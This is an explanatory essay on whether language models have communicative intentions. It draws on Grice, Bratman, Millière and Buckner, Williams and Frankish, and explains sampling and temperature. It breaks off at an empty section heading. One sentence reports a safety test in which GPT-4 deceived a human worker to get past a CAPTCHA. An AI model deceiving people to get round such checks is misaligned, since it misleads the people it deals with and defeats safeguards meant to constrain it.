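# Do language models have communicative intentions? Stability, hierarchy and rational coherence as tests

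## Speaker meaning, and how a language model writes a reply

A communicative intention is a speaker's aim to produce some effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognise that very aim. The philosopher Paul Grice put these intentions at the centre of his account of meaning in the 1950s, and much later philosophy of language has built on that account or disputed it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent sentences that people easily understand, but it remains an open question whether anyone or anything means something by them. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) described communicative intentions as relatively stable over time, often nested under more general intentions, and rationally coherent with the speaker's other intentions and beliefs. They argued that language models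 probably lack such intentions. Judging that claim requires knowing what Grice thought speaker meaning consists in and what a computer does when a model produces a reply.

### What a sentence means and what a speaker means

Suppose you ask a colleague to lunch and she answers, "I have a one o'clock class I'm not prepared for" (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics*, 2006). In English, this sentence means that the speaker has a one o'clock class and isn't prepared for it, whoever the speaker is. It doesn't mention lunch, but your colleague means that she isn't coming, and she expects you to work this out. Philosophers call what the words mean in the language *sentence meaning*, and what a person means by saying them on a particular occasion *speaker meaning*.

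Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, began with the difference between signs that people use and signs that merely occur. If a patient's spots mean measles, then the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, but the conductor may be mistaken and the bus may have empty seats. The conductor means something by the rings, whereas nobody means anything by the spots. Grice wanted to explain the kind of meaning the rings have, which he called nonnatural.

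Grice first rejected the idea that a sign gets this kind of meaning from its tendency to produce a certain belief in those who notice it. Many people put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers conclude that they are going to one, but putting on a tail coat does not mean "I am going to a dance" as those words do. A theory based on tendencies also cannot explain what a speaker means on one occasion, which may differ from what the sign usually means. Grice suspected that what a sign usually means has to be explained through what its users mean by it on particular occasions. He knew this was controversial, and it still is.

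### Grice's analysis, clause by clause

Daniel Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, reproduces the form that Grice gave his analysis in 1969. Lightly reworded, it says that a speaker means something by an utterance if and only if, for some audience, the speaker produces the utterance intending

1. that the audience respond in a particular way;
2. that the audience recognise that the speaker intends this response;
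3. that the audience respond in this way on the basis of that recognition.

"Utterance" here covers gestures and drawings as well as words. Grice spoke of "m-intentions". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, later writers called them communicative intentions because an attempt to communicate succeeds exactly when the audience recognises the intention behind it.

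The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates the analysis with a wordless example. You are driving at night and an oncoming driver flashes her lights. She intends you to believe that your lights are off, to recognize that she intends this, and to treat her intention as part of your reason for believing it. You work out why she flashed her lights and turn yours on.

Grice's own cases show why so many layers are needed. In one, a man leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will take B for the murderer. He intends to produce a belief, but he has not told the detective anything, and it would be odd to say that by leaving the handkerchief he meant that B did it. His plan works only if the detective doesn't realise that somebody planted the evidence. To mean something, then, a speaker must also intend the audience to recognise what he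 is trying to do.

Being open about one's aim is still not enough for speaker meaning. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt he intends her to recognize that intention. But he has shown her that John is dead rather than told her, and the head would have convinced her whatever she thought he intended. Grice gives this example alongside two more ordinary ones, in which a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, and a father leaves the china his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to find.

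Grice compares a photograph with a drawing to show what these cases lack. Suppose a man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X. Mr X will suspect his wife whatever the man's intention, just as he would if he had found the photograph by accident. If the man draws the scene instead, Mr X has reason to suspect her only if he recognizes that the man intends the drawing to inform him. Otherwise, he will take it for a doodle or an attempt at art. Grice therefore held that the man means something by showing the drawing but, in this sense, means nothing by showing the photograph.

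The same contrast holds when the speaker wants an action rather than a belief. A host could get a greedy visitor to leave by throwing a pound note out of the window, and the visitor would go after it without thinking about what the host wanted. If the host points to the door instead, the visitor leaves because he sees that the host wants him to. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving, but he means something only when he waves.

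One might object to this account that the intention behind a deliberate frown seems to make no difference, since people read displeasure off a spontaneous frown and would presumably read it off a deliberate one too. Grice replied that a deliberate frown has this effect only if the onlooker takes it as intended to convey displeasure. Someone who knew that the frown was deliberate but saw no such purpose in it (if an actor were practising an expression, say) would have no reason to think the frowner displeased.

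Grice also required that the recognition give the hearer a *reason* for the response, and not merely cause it. He imagined a man who blushes whenever he hears a special grunt and recognises that it is intended to make him blush. The grunter has all the intentions on the list, but Grice did not want to say that the grunt meant anything, because the recognition makes the man blush without giving him a reason to. Recognising an intention can, however, give someone a reason for a belief or a decision. A hearer who sees that a speaker wants him to believe something can accept it for that reason, or refuse to.

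Grice later changed his mind about what response a speaker intends. In 1957 he had said that a speaker who asserts something intends the hearer to believe it. In 1968 he proposed that the speaker intends the hearer to think that *the speaker* believes it, and often also hopes that the hearer will come to believe it. For orders, the intended response became the hearer's intention to act rather than the act itself. The change helps with cases like a student telling a teacher that the Battle of Waterloo was fought in 1815. The teacher already knows the date, so the student can hardly be trying to make the teacher believe it, but he can intend the teacher to think that he, the student, believes it.

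The American philosopher Stephen Schiffer found another gap in the analysis in 1972. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, Alice is at the piano when Bob comes in, and she sings "Moon Over Miami" as raucously as she can to get rid of him. She wants him to leave because he sees that she wants him gone, but she also wants him to think, wrongly, that she is counting on the noise to drive him out. Her intentions satisfy every clause of the analysis, yet Schiffer thought she does not mean that Bob should leave, since she is deceiving him about how her singing is supposed to work. One can add a clause that forbids this trick, but a more elaborate trick will satisfy the new clause too, and so on without end. Schiffer's remedy was to require common knowledge, meaning that speaker and audience both know of the intention, both know that the other knows, and so on indefinitely.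 Grice disagreed. Their disagreement concerns unusual cases, and the three clauses serve well enough as a working definition for ordinary assertions and requests.

A speaker does not have to run through these clauses before she speaks. Grice said he did not want to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought that speakers rarely have an explicit plan for what to convey, and that without one we presume they intend what people normally convey by those words. If that leaves doubt, we look at the situation. For example, a man who shouts for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Even so, there is dispute about how much thinking about other minds the clauses require.

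### Meaning something and wanting something further

Speakers usually want more than to be understood and believed. A man might try to impress a stranger at a party by telling her that he has climbed Everest. His communicative intention is that she believe he climbed it, partly because she recognises that he is telling her so. Her admiration, if it comes, depends on her believing him, not on her recognising that he wants to be admired, which would more likely spoil the effect. Grice held that if a speaker intends to produce one effect through recognition of his intention, and expects a further effect to follow from it, only the first intention, which Grice called primary, bears on what the speaker means.

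Harris gives a simpler example. Someone who says "buy me a drink" intends the hearer to form an intention to buy one, as a means to getting a drink. The hearer may understand the request and refuse it, in which case the speaker has communicated but doesn't get the drink.

An action can therefore be intended to change what somebody believes without being a case of speaker meaning. The man with the handkerchief wanted to change what the detective believed, but he did not tell the detective anything. Likewise, a machine that pursued goals by putting words on a screen would need something more to mean anything by them in Grice's sense.

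### From prompt to reply

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its *weights* or parameters. Millière and Buckner put the number of weights at between ten billion and a trillion for the models they surveyed. The function takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece. A chatbot produces a reply by running this computation over and over.

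The pieces are *tokens*, which may be whole words or fragments of words. A program splits the text into tokens before the model processes it, and the splits need not be where a linguist would put them. GPT-4's tokeniser, for example, divides "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Each token becomes a list of numbers, called a vector, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In the Transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, a mechanism called attention lets the model use earlier tokens when it processes each token, so the vector for "it" can take in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The numerical states inside the network during this process are its *activations*.

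At the top of the stack the network assigns a score z_i to every token i in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

p(x_t = i | x_1 ... x_{t-1}) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The left-hand side is the probability that the token in position t is i, given all the tokens that precede it. The sum on the right runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. After "The cat is on the", for instance, the distribution might give "mat" a probability of 0.5, "roof" 0.2 and "table" 0.1, and spread the rest thinly over many thousands of other tokens. (The figures are invented.)

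The network's part in the step ends with this distribution. A separate and much simpler procedure then picks one token, usually by *sampling*, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. With the figures above it would pick "roof" about one time in five. Developers can sharpen or flatten the distribution before the draw with a setting called temperature, or have the program always take the likeliest token. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the network computes a new distribution for the longer sequence, in which "The cat is on the roof" is now as much a part of the given text as anything the user typed. The cycle repeats until the draw lands on a special token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of a reply as a whole is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

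p(y_1 ... y_n | c) = p(y_1 | c) × p(y_2 | c, y_1) × ... × p(y_n | c, y_1 ... y_{n-1})

where c stands for the text that the model received at the outset and y_1 to y_n for the tokens of the reply. The text is what carries over from one step to the next. In practice the software also stores activations for the earlier tokens to save work, but it could compute them afresh from the same text and the same weights.

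The weights start out random, so the network's first predictions are no better than chance. During training, a program feeds the network text from books, websites, articles and computer code, compares its prediction at each point with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the difference. It repeats this over billions of steps. A network trained only in this way continues any text plausibly, but does not particularly favour continuations that are true, useful or polite.

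Developers therefore add *post-training*, further training that shapes how the model behaves as an assistant. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank replies to the same request. Developers train a second model on these rankings to score replies, then adjust the language model's weights so that its replies score higher. After training, the weights stay fixed while the model is in use, however long the conversation.

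The model gets all information specific to a conversation from the *prompt*, the text it receives before it replies. A chatbot's prompt typically includes the user's message, the conversation so far, and the service provider's instructions, which the user may never see. The prompt grows with each turn, and the software has to cut or condense whatever exceeds the *context window*, the maximum length of text the model can process at once.

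Two ways of using models extend this procedure without changing it. A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. The model generates this text token by token like any other, and because the text is already in the context when the answer begins, it affects the probabilities of the answer's tokens. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. When the model writes a command, such as one to search the web or run a program, the surrounding software carries it out, adds the result to the context and has the model continue, perhaps for hundreds of steps towards a single goal.

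Suppose someone describes a mushroom to a chatbot, asks whether to eat it, and gets the reply "I would leave that one alone." The words have their ordinary English meaning, and Millière and Buckner call it "hardly controversial" that language models' outputs are meaningful in this conventional sense. A human adviser who wrote the same sentence would probably also mean that the mushroom might be poisonous, and would intend the reader to believe this partly because the reader recognized the sentence as a warning. The chatbot's reply is produced by weights that were fixed before anyone mentioned a mushroom, activations at each step, a probability distribution that also allowed for quite different replies, a random draw, and a growing text that may include a chain of thought. At which point in this process, if any, could the system mean something?

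## What makes a state an intention, and the argument that language models have none

Grice explained what speakers mean in terms of what they intend, but he said little about what sort of state an intention is. Many philosophers now start from Michael Bratman's account in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Stability, hierarchy and rational coherence, the marks that Millière and Buckner look for in communicative intentions, are all part of Bratman's theory. But Bratman was thinking mainly of people who make plans for the afternoon or for next year, and it isn't obvious how much of his theory applies to what a speaker intends in the few seconds it takes to say something.

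### Intentions as parts of plans

Before Bratman, many philosophers tried to explain action with beliefs and desires alone. A woman goes to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there, and on this view her intention to go is just a suitable combination of that desire and that belief. Bratman thought this view leaves out what happens when people decide something in advance. Someone who would like to play basketball this afternoon (his example) may also want to finish some work, and she might act on either desire. Once she intends to play, she has settled the matter and normally stops weighing the pros and cons.

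She still has to work out how to get to the court and when to leave. Bratman called plans *partial* because people typically fix the end first and fill in the rest when they need to. The resulting intentions form a hierarchy, in which she intends to catch the half past three bus because she intends to play at four. She would be irrational if she never chose any means, although she knew that time was running out, or if she also intended to be at the dentist's at four. Her existing intentions therefore filter new options, so she can dismiss some without asking how attractive they are.

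On Bratman's account, a person can intend to do something without believing that she will succeed. A man may intend to stop at the bookshop on his way home while knowing that he may well forget and cycle past. But he cannot rationally intend to stop there while believing that he won't.

In this theory, stable intentions are useful because people have little time to deliberate and limited powers of reasoning, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own future actions. If the basketball player reopened the question every ten minutes, she would get little else done and her teammates couldn't rely on her. But she should think again if she hears that the court has flooded. For Bratman, a reasonable degree of stability consists in having good habits about when to reconsider.

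### A persistent goal, in symbols

Bratman's ideas appealed to computer scientists who wanted to build programs that plan. Two of them, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, put the element of commitment into a formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their central definition, in slightly simplified notation, is

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )

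Here x is an agent and p is a state of affairs. LATER p means p is false now but will be true at some time, and □¬p means p will never be true. BEL stands for belief. p is a GOAL if it holds in every course of events that fits the agent's choices. BEFORE(a, b) means a comes true before b.

An agent has p as a *persistent goal* if she has chosen for p to become true later, believes that p is not yet true, and will not give up the goal until she believes either that p has become true or that it never will. Roughly, she intends an action if she has the persistent goal of doing it while believing, just beforehand, that she is about to do it. The belief is required to rule out doing it by accident.

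Take the person who warns a walker about a mushroom. Let p be the walker's believing that the mushroom may be poisonous. The adviser has chosen a future in which he believes this, she thinks he doesn't believe it yet, and she will keep at it until she thinks he has got the message or never will. If he asks "What was that?", she says it again. (For a communicative intention in Grice's sense, p would also have to include the way in which the walker comes by his belief.)

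Cohen and Levesque described an agent committed in this way as fanatical. Suppose the adviser notices that the mushroom is an ordinary chanterelle. The walker still doesn't believe that it is dangerous, and she could still persuade him, so under the definition she has to keep trying. They therefore gave a second version, in which the agent may also drop the goal when she stops believing some further condition that was her reason for having it. Neither version has a minimum duration. A goal that lasts half a second is persistent if the agent dropped it because she had achieved it.

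### Millière and Buckner's argument

In their 2024 paper, Millière and Buckner discuss whether a model's words can refer to things in the world, then turn to communicative intentions. Even if the words do refer, they write, it doesn't follow that the model intends to assert, clarify, persuade or deceive. They doubt that it does, for the following reasons.

1. Communicative intentions are relatively determinate, stable over time, and integrated in a rationally coherent way with the agent's other intentions and beliefs. They are also often hierarchical.
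2. Language models cannot plan and pursue goals over long periods as people do. They may manage some fleeting coordination within a session, but they probably lack lasting intentions with others nested inside them.
3. Models are not answerable to a mostly coherent set of beliefs and goals of their own. Different prompts can lead a model to say radically different and mutually inconsistent things, between sessions and often between sentences.
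4. Since sampling is random, a model's replies to one and the same prompt can vary unpredictably.
5. So language models probably lack communicative intentions.

Millière and Buckner illustrate hierarchy with a philosophy professor giving a lecture. She intends to impart knowledge to her students, and this general intention includes many specific ones, such as explaining a counterpoint to utilitarianism. They illustrate incoherence with a model that tends to give correct information about birds when prompted to respond as a bird scientist, but may write that birds don't exist or are really robots when prompted to respond as a conspiracy theorist. They bring up both steering by prompts and the randomness of sampling while discussing coherence, though both also look like evidence about stability.

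They conclude only that a model arguably isn't trying to tell anybody anything, since it has no lasting aim of getting a message across to a given audience, and no intrinsic goals or autonomy from which such an aim could come. For the same reason, they doubt that an ambiguous sentence from a model has one definite meaning. They allow that a model may have something analogous to communicative intentions when a prompt sets it a goal and sub-goals emerge along the way, and they mention a safety test in which GPT-4 deceived a human worker to get past a CAPTCHA.

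Two years later, Millière and Buckner (2026) survey the field again in *The Philosophy of Language Models* and do not repeat the argument. They mention communicative intentions in an endnote about N. O. Attah, who argued in 2025 that the architecture of language models can support such intentions if one drops some overly demanding Gricean assumptions and defines the intentions by their functional role. They neither endorse his argument nor reply to it. They now apply the point about prompts to beliefs, since outputs that change from prompt to prompt count against the idea that a model has stable belief-like states.

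The 2026 survey is more guarded on planning and goals than the 2024 paper. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a model can do nothing more sophisticated than predict tokens because it was trained to predict them. They cite evidence in an endnote that some models look ahead to later moves in a game or later tokens in a text. They also discuss the philosopher Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to choose outputs that help it reach a goal over several steps. They think many systems built on language models arguably meet this standard. Butlin holds that a system with desires must also use its goals in practical reasoning and have acquired a coherent, integrated set of them through learning, whereas most of these systems get their goals from their designers. Millière and Buckner still regard the systems as closer to passive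 tools than to actors who start things themselves.

The claim that models cannot plan is the part of the 2024 argument most likely to go out of date, because it was an empirical claim about the models of the time. Even if models get better at reaching the goals that people give them, that alone will not answer the objection that they have no goals of their own.

### Does an intention have to have these marks?

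If it does, the conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is false. Millière and Buckner themselves say that communicative intentions are *often* hierarchical, which means that some are not. A passer-by who shouts "Look out!" at a cyclist has a communicative intention if anybody does. The intention lasts about a second, and it need not be part of any earlier plan.

Coherence is a slightly different case because Bratman's requirements are norms. They describe a rational person's intentions, and real people break them. If a forgetful host invites friends to dinner on a Friday when he also intends to be in Lisbon, we would still say he meant the invitation. He has made a mistake because he intends both things. So one or even several contradictions cannot show that a speaker has no intentions.

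There may be a limit, however. The philosopher Donald Davidson, among others, held that we can make sense of someone as having beliefs and intentions only if most of them fit together. If that is right, coherence is a condition on the whole system rather than on each intention. The bird example would then matter only as a sample of the model's general behavior, and we would need to know how common such conflicts are and whether both sets of replies belong to the same speaker.

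On a weaker reading, the marks are only typical of communicative intentions, and finding or failing to find them is evidence. This fits the many qualifications in the 2024 paper. It also means that the strength of the argument depends on how common it is for genuine communicative intentions to lack the mark in question. Write I for the hypothesis that a speaker has a communicative intention and M for the presence of some mark. By Bayes' theorem,

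P(I | ¬M) / P(¬I | ¬M) = [ P(I) / P(¬I) ] × [ P(¬M | I) / P(¬M | ¬I) ]

If we look for a mark of intention and don't find it, the odds in favour of an intention equal the odds before we looked, multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the probability that the mark would be missing if there were an intention, divided by the probability that it would be missing if there were none. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all genuine communicative intentions serve no wider plan, and that things without intentions never show any hierarchy. The ratio is then 0.5 divided by 1, so failing to find hierarchy only halves the odds. If just one genuine intention in a hundred lacked hierarchy, failing to find it would cut the odds to a hundredth of what they were. We can't simply multiply the reductions for stability, hierarchy and coherence, because the marks aren't independent. A system that cannot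 hold on to a goal will not have much success in nesting other goals under it.

### Speech that takes a few seconds

Philosophers distinguish *proximal* intentions, to do something now, from *distal* intentions, to do something later. Bratman began with distal ones because he thought his predecessors had concentrated too much on what a person intends while acting. His reasons for expecting intentions to be stable concern the time between deciding and acting, and in conversation there is often hardly any. For example, someone at dinner notices that her food is bland and says, "Could you pass the salt?" Even the professor has to form the intention behind her answer more or less on the spot when a student asks something unexpected.

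Grice's analysis fits such cases without adjustment. It concerns what the speaker intends in producing the utterance, and does not require that she had the intention a minute earlier or still has it a minute later. If communicative intentions are what Grice described, much of what Millière and Buckner say about sustained, long-term intentions is irrelevant.

An intention still needs some stability, because it has to guide the speaker's choice of words until the end of the sentence. If a speaker set out to warn someone and lost that aim halfway through, the rest of the sentence would be part of a warning only by luck. Under the third clause of Cohen and Levesque's definition, the intention also lasts a little beyond the last word. If the hearer looks puzzled, a speaker who was trying to get something across will normally rephrase it, and she will stop when he has understood or when she thinks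 it hopeless, which might take only seconds or a minute. Neither Grice nor Cohen and Levesque require her to say the same thing on another day, or to have said the same thing if she had been in a different mood.

Millière and Buckner could accept all this but apply the requirement to the speaker instead of the intention. They might say that a request for salt is real because it comes from a person with lasting tastes and purposes, and that the professor's improvised answer is part of a course she planned over the summer. Their remark about intrinsic goals and autonomy suggests something like this. The hard case for this view is a patient with severe amnesia, who loses any new plan within minutes but can ask for a glass of water and mean it. A defender can reply that the patient does have a lasting background, because he keeps the tastes, attachments and beliefs he had before his illness.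 This reply is fair, but it shifts the dispute from how long an intention lasts to whether the speaker has any goals of its own.

### Williams's five marks

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, collected properties that philosophers associate with intentions of any kind, communicative or not, and asked how far states inside language models have them. In *#26 Iwan Williams*, an AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview about his paper, he explains five such properties but does not offer them as an agreed definition.

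He calls the most basic one *directive function*. If there is no beer in the fridge, someone who believes there is should change the belief, while someone who intends there to be should put some in. *Distality* is how far in the future the intended action lies. People may intend to click their fingers now, to retire decades later, or to do something at any time in between. *Abstraction* is how much detail the intention leaves open. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, whereas someone who intends to get a well-paid job has left almost everything open.

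Williams relies on Bratman to explain *commitment* and *planning*. Commitment involves choosing between desires. Someone can want both to eat chocolate cake and to lose weight, but when she intends to eat the cake she has chosen between them, so people's intentions tend to be consistent. Commitment also means that people tend to stick to a choice until they have a reason to reconsider it. Planning is the effect of an intention on further reasoning. A person who intends to go on holiday next summer has to choose a place, buy tickets and rule out whatever would clash with the trip.

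Most of these criteria overlap with Millière and Buckner's. Stability is half of what Williams calls commitment, coherence covers the other half and part of planning, and hierarchy draws on distality, abstraction and the choice of means. Their list has no counterpart to directive function, which matters because a state can meet all three of their criteria without being an intention. A well-informed person's beliefs about birds, for example, are stable, range from the general to the specific, and cohere with one another. An intention also has to make the system bring something about.

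Whether anything in a language model has a directive function depends partly on what a function is. If a state's function is just its causal role, it is enough that the state steers the output. Many philosophers also require that the state was selected for its effects. They say a heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that pumped blood helped earlier animals survive. Williams points out in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview that a model in its first phase of training only predicts the next token of existing texts and does not write anything. A state that later steers its writing might then be a side effect of learning to predict. If developers then train the model on text it generates, they may select states because of what those states make it write. Some models might therefore have directive states in the stricter sense, while others have them only in the weaker one.

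Williams examined two kinds of internal state that other researchers had found, one connected with the task a model is carrying out and the other with words it is about to write. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, these states resemble intentions in many ways but differ from human intentions in important ones. In the interview, he says the case is fairly strong for distality, abstraction and planning, and weakest for commitment. States that favour different outcomes can be active in a model at the same time, each making its own outcome more likely, without any of them settling the outcome. He leaves open the possibility that researchers may find another state that does.

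Bratman describes a man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target with a missile in each. The man knows that the games are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. It may still be sensible to try for both, since this improves his chance of hitting one. Bratman argued that the man doesn't intend to hit either target. If he intended to hit one, he would by the same reasoning intend to hit the other, and it would be irrational to have two intentions that he knows to be incompatible. Yet he is not playing irrationally. Bratman also held that if the man does hit a target, he hits it intentionally. So behaviour can be directed at a goal, and even be intentional, without a settled intention to reach that goal. The states that Williams describes may be closer to the player's two attempts than to a plan.

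Williams suspects that "Do language models have intentions?" may not have a yes-or-no answer. If intentions are a cluster of features that come in degrees, it may be more informative to say which features a system has than to classify it as having or lacking intentions. Speaker meaning would then presumably come in degrees too, since Grice defined it in terms of intentions. Williams has defended a similar view of assertion; according to PhilPeople, he and Tim Bayne proposed a category of "proto-assertion" for chatbots. He and several colleagues have also argued that some generative models may have all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for being the author of a work of art.

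### Inner states or successful predictions

Williams looks inside the network for states that play the role of intentions. Other philosophers think one can ascribe intentions without looking inside. This disagreement affects how one would apply any of the tests.

According to *representationalism*, having a belief or an intention requires an inner state with the right content and the right causal role. Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that researchers can check: the state must carry information about the thing it represents, and the system must use that information. To test whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural, for example, researchers train a simple program to predict the answer from the model's activations. They then alter those activations and see whether the model chooses the wrong form of the verb. To establish an intention in the same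 way, they would have to find a state that carries information about what the model is going to try to communicate, and then show that changing the state changes the reply's aim.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) think language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representing things. They are less sure that the models have the stable dispositions to act that would justify attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to them. So a philosopher can accept that a model has representations and still doubt that any of them is an intention.

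According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict what it does. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Someone who takes his *intentional stance* towards a system works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act rationally on that basis. If this yields reliable predictions that one couldn't feasibly get another way, Dennett holds that the system really has those beliefs and desires, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to each of them.

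A system can meet one of the two standards without meeting the other. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a huge table prepared by a team of people. Treating the machine as a well-informed speaker would predict its replies, so on a purely behavioural version of interpretationism it would have beliefs. A representationalist would say that it has none, and Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that such a machine would not be intelligent. They also argue that language models are more than lookup tables because they can produce genuinely new text.

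For a representationalist, a stable intention is an inner state that persists and keeps shaping the reply, and two identically worded replies might come from quite different states. An interpretationist asks whether one description of the speaker's aim keeps predicting what it writes. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods of mapping inner states onto beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile to support claims about these attitudes, and that researchers should ground such claims in behaviour. Ward and colleagues offer a formal definition of intention meant for inferring a model's intentions from what it does. But behaviour often fits more than one aim, as the next argument shows.

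### Frankish's dilemma

In *What are large language models doing?*, the philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) adopts Dennett's standard to give language models the benefit of the doubt. He applied it to ChatGPT by asking about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. ChatGPT replied that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, that he was not in Rome on his wedding day, and that his bride was in Berdychiv too. When Frankish described a woman called Sally, who wants to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it recommended Berdychiv. Frankish thinks one could have predicted these replies only by ascribing to the model the belief that Balzac was married there. The pattern isn't perfect, since on another trial the answer was Paris, but he concludes that language models have a great many beliefs by Dennett's standard.

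Beliefs alone do not move anyone to act. People say things because they also want to inform, warn or persuade somebody. Dennett's method is to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have given its needs, and Frankish sees no need that a language model could satisfy by informing anyone. People have to cooperate to survive and raise children, whereas a model doesn't have to keep itself alive. Frankish therefore faces a dilemma, because treating the model as a system that says things for reasons gives him good predictions, yet he has no grounds for ascribing to it the communicative desires that are the usual reasons for saying things.

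Frankish instead ascribes a different desire to the model. We can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as wanting to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game or hopes to impress anyone. Similarly, Frankish proposes that a language model wants to play the *chat game*. The player receives text from an unknown source and has to produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, which Grice summed up as being suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. A prompt can change the rules for one session, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this interpretation, the model wrote that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believed this and took it to be a good move, but it was not asserting this to Frankish or trying to inform him. Frankish calls models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but only one goal.

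Frankish answers the objection that people could be playing the chat game too. He says it might be simpler to interpret us that way if we did nothing but talk, but what people say is connected with everything else they do. Someone who tells you that the last bus has gone will probably also start walking, and to predict both we have to ascribe more than a desire to make conversation. This is a good answer for the chatbots Frankish discusses, but it is less secure for a model that runs as an agent. If such a system tells a user that a file is corrupt and then restores it from a backup, its words are also connected with its other behaviour, and a desire to chat alone no longer predicts all of it.

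Other philosophers who judge models by their behaviour reject Frankish's starting point. As Millière and Buckner explain, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever begin with acts such as answering a question. They argue that we reliably recognise when somebody has answered a question, and that by the same everyday standards chatbots answer questions all the time. In their view, answering makes sense only if there are beliefs and intentions behind it, so our justification for saying that a chatbot answered also justifies attributing beliefs and intentions to it. Frankish would presumably reply that the chatbot has only made a move that looks like an answer. The two sides can agree about every word the model produces and still disagree about whether an interpreter should begin with what the system needs or with what it appears to be doing.

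Frankish reaches a conclusion close to Millière and Buckner's without relying on instability. On his account, a model has one goal and keeps it under every prompt. The bird scientist and the conspiracy theorist are two rounds of the chat game under different rules, and in each round the model has smaller aims that serve the larger one. Such a system could do quite well on stability and hierarchy, and reasonably well on coherence, without meaning anything by its words in Grice's sense, because it isn't trying to have an effect on anybody. A chess program can likewise pursue checkmate steadily through a long game, making a series of well-chosen threats, without telling its opponent anything.

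## Stability within a reply: what random sampling shows

Millière and Buckner (2024) doubt that language models have communicative intentions, partly because a model's answer to the same prompt can change between trials, since a program draws the tokens at random. If a walker asks a chatbot about the same mushroom twice and gets first a warning and then a recipe, it is hard to believe that the chatbot had settled on warning him. But replies usually differ in much smaller ways, and random draws are not the only cause of the differences.

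### Temperature

Developers control how much the random draw matters with the *temperature*, a number T by which the program divides every score before it applies the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 0.73, and the second has the remaining 0.27. At 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles the scores to 4 and 2, and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. At 2, they would be 0.62 and 0.38. Raising the temperature therefore brings the two probabilities closer together, but the first token remains more likely at any temperature.

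Even a small chance of picking a less likely token at each step adds up over a long reply. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.99 at each of a hundred steps, the program would still pick a different token at least once in about 63 replies out of 100, since 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. Two replies can therefore differ even if the network gave one token a high probability at every step.

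As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1. A program can't divide by zero, so "temperature 0" in practice means always taking the token with the highest score. Replies can still vary at this setting, even though the choice of token is no longer random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

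The replies varied because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can make a difference. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A chatbot service processes users' requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the service is, and it affects the order of the additions. This can change the scores slightly, which is enough to change the reply when two tokens are nearly tied. When the engineers switched to routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

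Developers can get repeatable replies even at higher temperatures. The program's "random" draws come from a formula that always produces the same series of numbers from the same starting value, called a seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that users of SGLang, a program for running language models, can set the seed for each request and get deterministic output at temperatures above 0.

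The mere fact that replies vary between trials is weak evidence about whether a model has communicative intentions. Given the same text, the network computes the same scores whether the developer fixes the random seed or lets it vary, and it would be odd if that choice determined whether the model had such intentions. A system that always gives the same reply also need not mean anything by it, as Block's imaginary lookup table shows. It matters more what varies and where in the process the variation arises.

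### Wording, content and purpose

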